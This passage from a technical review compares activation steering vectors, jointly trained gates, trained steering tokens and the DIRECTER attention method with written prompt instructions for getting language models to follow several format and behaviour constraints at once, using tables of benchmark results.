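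They tested nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Each of the 126 pairs combined one of nine output languages with one of 14 behavioural directions, such as formal or informal, and funny or serious. The score is a harmonic mean of the attribute scores and, where applicable, a rating of the answer's relevance.

| Method | Average score for two attributes |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
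| Second gate trained with the first fixed | 78.3 |
| Written instructions | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Constant strengths, added | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |

ORBIT did no better than plain addition in this test, so its advantage with personality traits doesn't carry over to output language. It scored 77.9 with English as the target language and 22.4 with Arabic.

The vectors in these pairs had low cosine similarities, and the gates used the same vectors as the constant-strength method. The large improvement therefore came from choosing better strengths, not from changing the angles between vectors. But the constant-strength method added every vector at every layer, so its score of 49.6 doesn't measure how well the vectors would work if each were added at one well-chosen layer.

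The rise from 64.8 to 82.5 also can't be attributed entirely to removed interference. Joint training exposes the gates to additional texts that show both attributes, which may have made them better at the task. Giving the separately trained gates the same extra texts, with one vector active at a time, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Joint training changed how the gates in Llama 3.1 8B set the strengths of the two vectors. The average product of the strengths' sizes rose from 0.08 to 0.46, and the share of cases in which both strengths had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%. The gates had learned to act together more strongly, and often to add one vector while subtracting the other.

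The length of the combined push also rose from 77% to 79% of the sum of the two separate lengths, which the researchers interpret as less cancellation. However, two perpendicular pushes of equal size always give 71%, and unequal ones give more, so nearly perpendicular vectors would be expected to give about these percentages whether or not they interfere later.

Joint gates preserved the model's knowledge much better than constant strengths did. Average accuracy on four benchmarks, in two Llama models, was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with two jointly gated vectors and 41.6% with two constant ones. With three vectors, the averages were 61.2% and 39.2%. Two jointly gated vectors still lowered accuracy by nearly seven percentage points on questions that required no change in the model's behaviour.

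### Following one objective

A method can calculate a new steering direction from the model's current activations instead of combining fixed vectors. It needs a trained classifier that estimates from the activations whether each concept is present. The classifier's boundary separates activations that have the concept from those that don't. *Steering Vector Fields* (2026) combines several concept boundaries into a single objective, which is higher when the activations are on the desired side of every boundary. The new direction is the gradient of this objective, the direction in which a small step improves it fastest.

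In a simple version with straight boundaries, let pₖ be the estimated probability that concept k is present, and wₖ the direction perpendicular to its boundary. If the objective is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, its gradient is:

Σₖ (1 − pₖ) · wₖ

If the probability is 0.9 for lowercase and 0.2 for brevity, the weights are 0.1 and 0.8, so most of the push is toward brevity. With curved boundaries, the directions also change with the state, which is impossible with fixed vectors.

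The directions can still conflict. Suppose both have length 1, their cosine is −0.45, and the weights are 0.1 for lowercase and 0.8 for the other direction. The net push along the lowercase direction is 0.1 − 0.45 · 0.8 = −0.26, so the step makes lowercase less likely. The lowercase weight then grows, and further steps could make up for this drop, but a method that takes one small step per token can't correct the balance at that token.

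K-Steering, a related method by Oozeer and colleagues, uses a single classifier with curved boundaries for all the attributes. Ghasemi and colleagues ran it with one step per token as a baseline for ORBIT. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average rating for pairs of tones was 4.90, slightly below the unsteered 4.98, and the rating for pairs of traits rose only from 1.69 to 1.82. Gurgurov and colleagues also tested it on their 126 pairs of a language and a behaviour, and it scored 43.2, below plain addition. Both teams were proposing rival methods, but they got similar results on different tasks. K-Steering also takes more computation than adding a few stored vectors, because it calculates a gradient through the classifier at every generated token.

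### Adding a new instruction later

The methods differ greatly in how much work a new instruction takes. None of the experiments in this table used programs to check casing, punctuation, word limits or required words. Output language is the only format constraint in these experiments.

| Method | What a new instruction requires | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Setting new coordinates | a vector and its scale, then new coordinates for each combination | traits, truthfulness, toxicity, bias |
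| ORBIT | two directions, then a new shared subspace for each combination | traits, tone, rated helpfulness and verbosity |
| MAT-Steer | retraining all the vectors and gates | truthfulness, toxicity, bias, rated answer quality |
| Gates trained together | its own gates, then joint training for each combination | output language with behaviours |
| Second gate trained with the first fixed | a gate trained alongside an existing one | output language with behaviours |
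| K-Steering | retraining the shared classifier | traits, tone, output language with behaviours |

The objection by Radevski and colleagues applies well to MAT-Steer because its orthogonality penalty compares every pair of vectors during training, so adding a vector changes what the others should be. One could freeze the old vectors and train only the new one to be perpendicular to them, but the new one might then lose any part of its instruction shared with an older vector.

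The objection is too strong for the new coordinates and ORBIT. Both calculate what they need from the few vectors in the current request, so the calculation is small. Neither requires training or changes to the rest of the library. However, ORBIT's optional boost does require a search for the right size for each combination.

Even so, adding a vector can change how the existing ones behave when they are used together. With the new coordinates, z₁ depends on which other vectors are in the set, so adding a third vector can change how far the method moves the state along the first. In ORBIT, a third attribute changes both the shared subspace and the target direction. A pair that worked well would therefore need to be tested again with the third, though not retrained.

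Contextual gates have no orthogonality constraint, but developers must still know each combination in advance to train the gates jointly. A library of 50 instructions has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Training one set of gates takes little compute compared with training a language model, but training a set for every combination would defeat the purpose of a reusable library. Gates trained separately avoid this problem but score much lower.

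Training a second gate with the first fixed comes closest to adding an instruction to an existing library, and it scored only about four points below joint training. But the second gate is trained with only one other gate, and may do worse with a different one or alone. The main results also report only a combined score, so they don't show whether adding the second attribute weakened the first. It might work better to train each new gate once, with a different random selection of the other vectors active on each example, and then test it on combinations left out of training.

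With a single objective, how much retraining a new instruction requires depends on how the classifier is built. K-Steering's shared classifier must be retrained for every new set of attributes. If each concept had its own boundary, trained separately, a new instruction would only add one term to the objective, and the existing boundaries could stay the same. Each step would still be a compromise between the terms, so the new instruction could weaken an old one even though the old one's boundary hadn't changed.

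## Is adding vectors better than writing the instructions in the prompt?

For verifiable constraints, writing the instructions in the prompt usually works better than using vectors instead. Adding vectors to written instructions can help, mostly in models that often ignore the prompt. Trained input tokens are a stronger substitute for written instructions than activation vectors, and in Qwen models they match or beat written instructions for two or three constraints at once.

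### Vectors in place of written instructions

Summed vectors almost always failed when Radevski and colleagues tested them on Qwen3-8B, but the test used a single layer and a large multiplier, which probably understated how well vectors can work. Stolfo and colleagues chose a layer for each format vector and used one vector at a time, and average compliance was still much lower than with written instructions.

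Written instructions have an advantage partly because they can state an exact word count or closing phrase, which an averaged vector captures poorly, and the model can attend to those words at any point in the answer. For casing, a vector's general push can be enough because it is useful at every token. In two small models, the casing vectors worked better than the written instructions.

The comparison also depends on how well the model obeys the prompt. Kang and colleagues found that vectors worked better than written instructions when the task was to control the output language and suppress refusals, but generally not when it was to control the output language and keep the response short. A likely reason is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests even when the prompt demands an answer, but don't train them to resist requests for brevity.

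*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) compared steering vectors with prompting in 13 models. Both methods were used to control the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries, none of which is a verifiable constraint. Steering generally had the stronger effect in small models, but the two were about equal in larger ones because prompting improved more with size. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, while strong steering made models repeat themselves or invent facts that suited the requested sentiment, an error that a format check would miss.

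A vector may also be weak for instructions that the model tends to ignore, because it is derived from how the model processes the written instruction. Stolfo and colleagues suggest computing the vector without the prompts on which the model did not follow the instruction. They also added vectors from instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models to the base versions, which lack that training. This improved compliance with format instructions, and in the 2-billion-parameter model it worked better than using the base model's own vectors.

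### Vectors on top of written instructions

If a model already follows an instruction 90% of the time, adding a vector can raise compliance by at most ten percentage points, and it can damage answers that would have complied without it. This may be why Stolfo and colleagues got mixed results on prompts with written instructions. The brevity vector helped with every sentence limit, but format vectors gave a significant gain only in Phi-3. Neither pair of vectors gave a significant gain.

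A vector can be weaker when the prompt also contains the instruction. In Gemma 3 12B, Braun and colleagues got about the same change in sentiment from a multiplier of 0.5 with a matching prompt as from 1.5 without one. If this also holds for verifiable constraints, it would be especially useful for combinations, because using every vector at a third of its strength would also cut the cross-terms and the total push to a third. The advantage of combining prompting with steering shrank at higher strengths, which also suggests using weak vectors.

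### One trained token per constraint

Radevski and colleagues replace each written instruction with a steering token, a trained vector placed after the question as if it were another word. They train it by self-distillation, which means that the model learns from its own behaviour. The model processes each question with the written instruction I, then again with the steering token b instead. Training changes only the token, to bring the two sets of next-word probabilities closer together:

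L_match = KL(P(y | x, I) ‖ P(y | x, b))

Here x is the question, y is an answer, and KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, with zero meaning they are identical. The data for each constraint consist of 50,000 questions, ten phrasings of the instruction, and answers written by a larger Qwen model.

They then train a composition token, which goes between two steering tokens and works like the word "and". The model's behaviour with both written instructions is now the target. The steering tokens stay fixed, so the composition token has to learn how to combine them rather than change what each one means. An orthogonality term discourages it from resembling any of them:

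L = L_match + 0.5 · Σ_b cos(e_and, e_b)²

Here e_and is the composition token's vector, e_b is a steering token's vector, and the sum covers the steering tokens used at this stage. Unlike the penalty in MAT-Steer, this term leaves the steering tokens unchanged, so a new constraint needs its own steering token but doesn't require retraining the others.

The four constraints held out of the composition training still had fully trained steering tokens, so "unseen" combinations are new only to the composition token. The figures below come from the paper's main comparison of methods:

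| Joint success in Qwen3-8B | Two constraints, "seen" | Two constraints, "unseen" | Three constraints, "seen" | Three constraints, "unseen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Steering tokens side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| Steering tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 47.1% |
| Steering tokens with the composition token | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
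| The same, plus written instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |

With the composition token, steering tokens did about as well as written instructions on "seen" combinations and about five points better on "unseen" ones. The paper's table on model size has slightly different scores for written instructions. For example, it lists 52.1% instead of 54.0% for three "unseen" constraints, which would widen the tokens' lead from 5.5 to 7.4 points.

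The tokens' lead on "unseen" pairs seems to come mainly from combining constraints better, not from following each one better. For a single held-out constraint, tokens succeeded 83.2% of the time and written instructions 81.6%. If success on a held-out constraint were independent of success on a "seen" one, both would be met about 79% of the time with tokens and 77% with instructions. The measured rates were 76.9% and 71.8%, so written instructions fell further below the expected rate. The comparison is rough because some "unseen" pairs contain two held-out constraints.

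### Results in other models and with four constraints

The advantage over written instructions is less consistent outside the Qwen family. This table shows joint success for three "unseen" constraints:

| Model | Written instructions | Tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6% | 60.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.0% | 59.5% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 68.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3, 3B | 33.8% | 33.9% | 43.4% |
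| Llama 3, 8B | 40.2% | 39.5% | 52.9% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 32.5% | 35.5% | 37.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 30.9% | 28.4% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.1% | 18.8% | 26.7% |

On "seen" pairs in SmolLM3, tokens alone scored 68.0% and written instructions alone scored 74.2%. Using both beat written instructions alone in every model in the table. The gain was often large where written instructions worked poorly, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but it was small in SmolLM3. Some of the gain might come from giving each instruction twice. A prompt that repeats the written instructions would test this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

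Radevski and colleagues also trained a steering token for JSON output and tested four constraints at once in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy was 53.5% with tokens alone, 64.4% with written instructions and 67.5% with both. With tokens alone, accuracy differed by an average of 60 points between the best and worst order of the same four constraints. The researchers see the result as evidence that the composition token learned a general way to combine constraints. But although steering with that token had beaten written instructions on three constraints in this model, it did worse than them on four.

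They also call the orthogonality term critical, but its importance depends on the composition token's starting value. When the token started as a copy of the model's ordinary "and", removing the term in Qwen3-4B lowered joint success on "unseen" pairs from 70.8% to 55.2%. When the token started at zero, as in the main experiments, joint success fell only from 69.1% to 66.9%. Halving the term's weight gave a lower score than removing it, which suggests that small differences between these training runs may be chance.

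### What the tokens suggest about activation vectors

Most of the difference between steering tokens and activation vectors in this experiment has some cause other than the vectors' lack of a learned way to combine. Steering tokens placed side by side, with no training on combinations, met 62.1% of "unseen" pairs, while the summed vectors met 0.5%. The composition token added another 15 points.

One possible cause is that the model reads a steering token through attention, as it reads a written word, so each part of the answer can use it to a different degree and at different layers. The summed vectors instead changed the model's activations at layer 10 by the same amount for every token they were applied to. Steering tokens also resemble written instructions in content. The vector for the French token was closest to the model's vector for the word "French", though this is partly because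 training started from the average of the vectors for the words in the instruction.

Training is another possible cause, since 50,000 examples shape each steering token directly, while an activation vector gets no such training. The LM-Steer baseline used the same training questions and still failed on most pairs, which could mean that training alone isn't enough. However, the way Radevski and colleagues combined its matrices adds a complication. Each constraint has two trained matrices, P and Q, which are multiplied together. The researchers added the P matrices and the Q matrices separately before multiplying:

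(P₁ + P₂)(Q₁ + Q₂) = P₁Q₁ + P₂Q₂ + P₁Q₂ + P₂Q₁

The last two products mix matrices from different constraints, and the model never trained with them. They could have caused some of the failures.

Learning how to combine constraints seems to matter more as their number grows. For three "unseen" constraints, the composition token raised joint success from 33.2% to 59.5%, and the ordinary word "and" gave about half that gain. Contextual gates for activation vectors also worked better when trained together, so vectors may need some joint adjustment too, though not necessarily a composition token.

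### Making the model attend more to written instructions

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, keep the instructions in the prompt and increase their influence. (This is a different Kang from the one who studied output language and brevity.) Their method, DIRECTER, edits the key-value cache, where the model stores information about earlier tokens for use in attention. It doesn't use instruction steering vectors.

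Each earlier token has a key, and the model compares it with a query from the current token to get a score. A higher score gives that earlier token more influence. DIRECTER multiplies the keys of the instruction tokens by 100, which also multiplies their scores by 100. For each new token, it does the following:

1. It runs the model normally and notes the most likely next token.
2. It runs the model again with the larger keys in every layer.
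3. It accepts the new result if the token now ranked first had at least half the probability of the original favourite in the normal run.
4. Otherwise, it halves the number of steered layers and tries again, keeping those where scaling the keys has the largest effect.
5. If no attempt passes, it uses the normal result.

Suppose the normal run gives "The" a probability of 40% and "the" 25%. When steering towards lowercase, DIRECTER can choose "the", because 25% is more than half of 40%, but it would reject "the" at 15%. This limit helps prevent oversteering, but it also stops DIRECTER from forcing a word that has a very low probability in the normal run, so the method strengthens instructions that the model is already close to following.

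Kang and Kim tested steering on IFEval, where some prompts contain several constraints. With steering, the share of prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction rose from 73.5% to 78.8%, and the share of individual instructions it followed rose from 81.5% to 84.8%. One prompt asked for a song in double quotation marks without the words "Taylor", "Swift" or "Together". The unsteered answer used "Together", while the steered answer avoided all three words.

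The DIRECTER results aren't separated by number of constraints, so it isn't clear whether the method helps as much with three instructions as with one. The larger rise in the prompt-level score doesn't settle this, because there are fewer prompts than instructions, so each additional prompt that passes raises the score more.

The method could also make instructions compete for attention. If two instruction tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.9, they normally get similar shares of attention. Multiplying the scores by 100 makes them 200 and 190, so the first token gets over 20,000 times as much attention as the second. The model won't necessarily ignore the second instruction, because other attention heads and layers may give it more attention, but the method has no mechanism to balance the two.

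The gains were smaller in the other models. The average gain across the prompt-level and instruction-level scores was 4.3 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.3 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.9 to 3.2 in three Qwen2.5 models. Scaling random prompt tokens instead of the instructions still raised the score by 1.7 points in Llama 3.1 8B, so not all of the improvement comes from emphasising the instructions.

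Better prompting can also achieve some of the same effect. Enclosing the instructions in asterisks raised prompt-level accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B to 75.3%. On maths problems that required JSON output, DIRECTER raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 79.2% to 99.1%. But including worked examples in the prompt raised it to 98.9%, with equally accurate solutions.

### Practical costs

The methods require different amounts of preparation and different access to the model:

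| Method | Preparation for a new constraint | Cost during use | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | writing it | a few extra input tokens | text only |
| Activation vector | 20 to about 450 examples, plus a search for layer and strength | one small addition per vector and token | residual stream |
| Steering token | training on 50,000 examples | one extra input token, plus composition tokens | input vectors, and gradients for training |
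| DIRECTER | marking the instruction in the prompt | slower generation and a delay at the start | key-value cache |

Extracting an activation vector takes little compute, but finding a good layer and strength for it can take many trial answers. Kang and colleagues tested a grid of 20 settings on 70 questions, which required 1,400 answers for one vector in one model. Searching the same grid jointly for two vectors would mean 400 settings and 28,000 answers, and for three it would mean 560,000 answers. Reusing the settings found for each vector alone avoids the joint search, but those settings may be too strong in combination.

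Keywords add to this work because each word needs its own vector, and Stolfo and colleagues also had to search for a suitable strength. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which steers models towards particular words, avoids a separate search for each word by using one layer and strength per model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a search over all 32 layers and ten strengths led to layer 11 and a strength of 1.7. Sharing a layer makes new words easier to add, but using several of these vectors at once would mean summing them at the same layer, which produces the usual cross-terms.

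DIRECTER needs no search for each constraint, but it requires identifying which words in the prompt are instructions. In the main tests, another model had rewritten the prompts to separate the instructions from the task. When Llama 3.1 8B identified the instructions in the original prompts itself, the gain in prompt-level accuracy fell from 5.3 points to 2.2. The method also reduced generation speed by about 16% and increased the average wait for the first token from 0.03 to 1.16 seconds, a delay that matters most for short answers.

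Of these methods, only written instructions are available to someone who uses a model through a text-only service. They are also easy to reuse with a new model, while vectors and steering tokens generally have to be remade and retested. Vectors make more sense for an organisation that runs its own model and applies the same few constraints to many requests, since it can do the search once and reuse the result. Even then, replacing "Answer in German. Use 70–90 words" saves only a few input tokens, so the main reason to add vectors would be better compliance.
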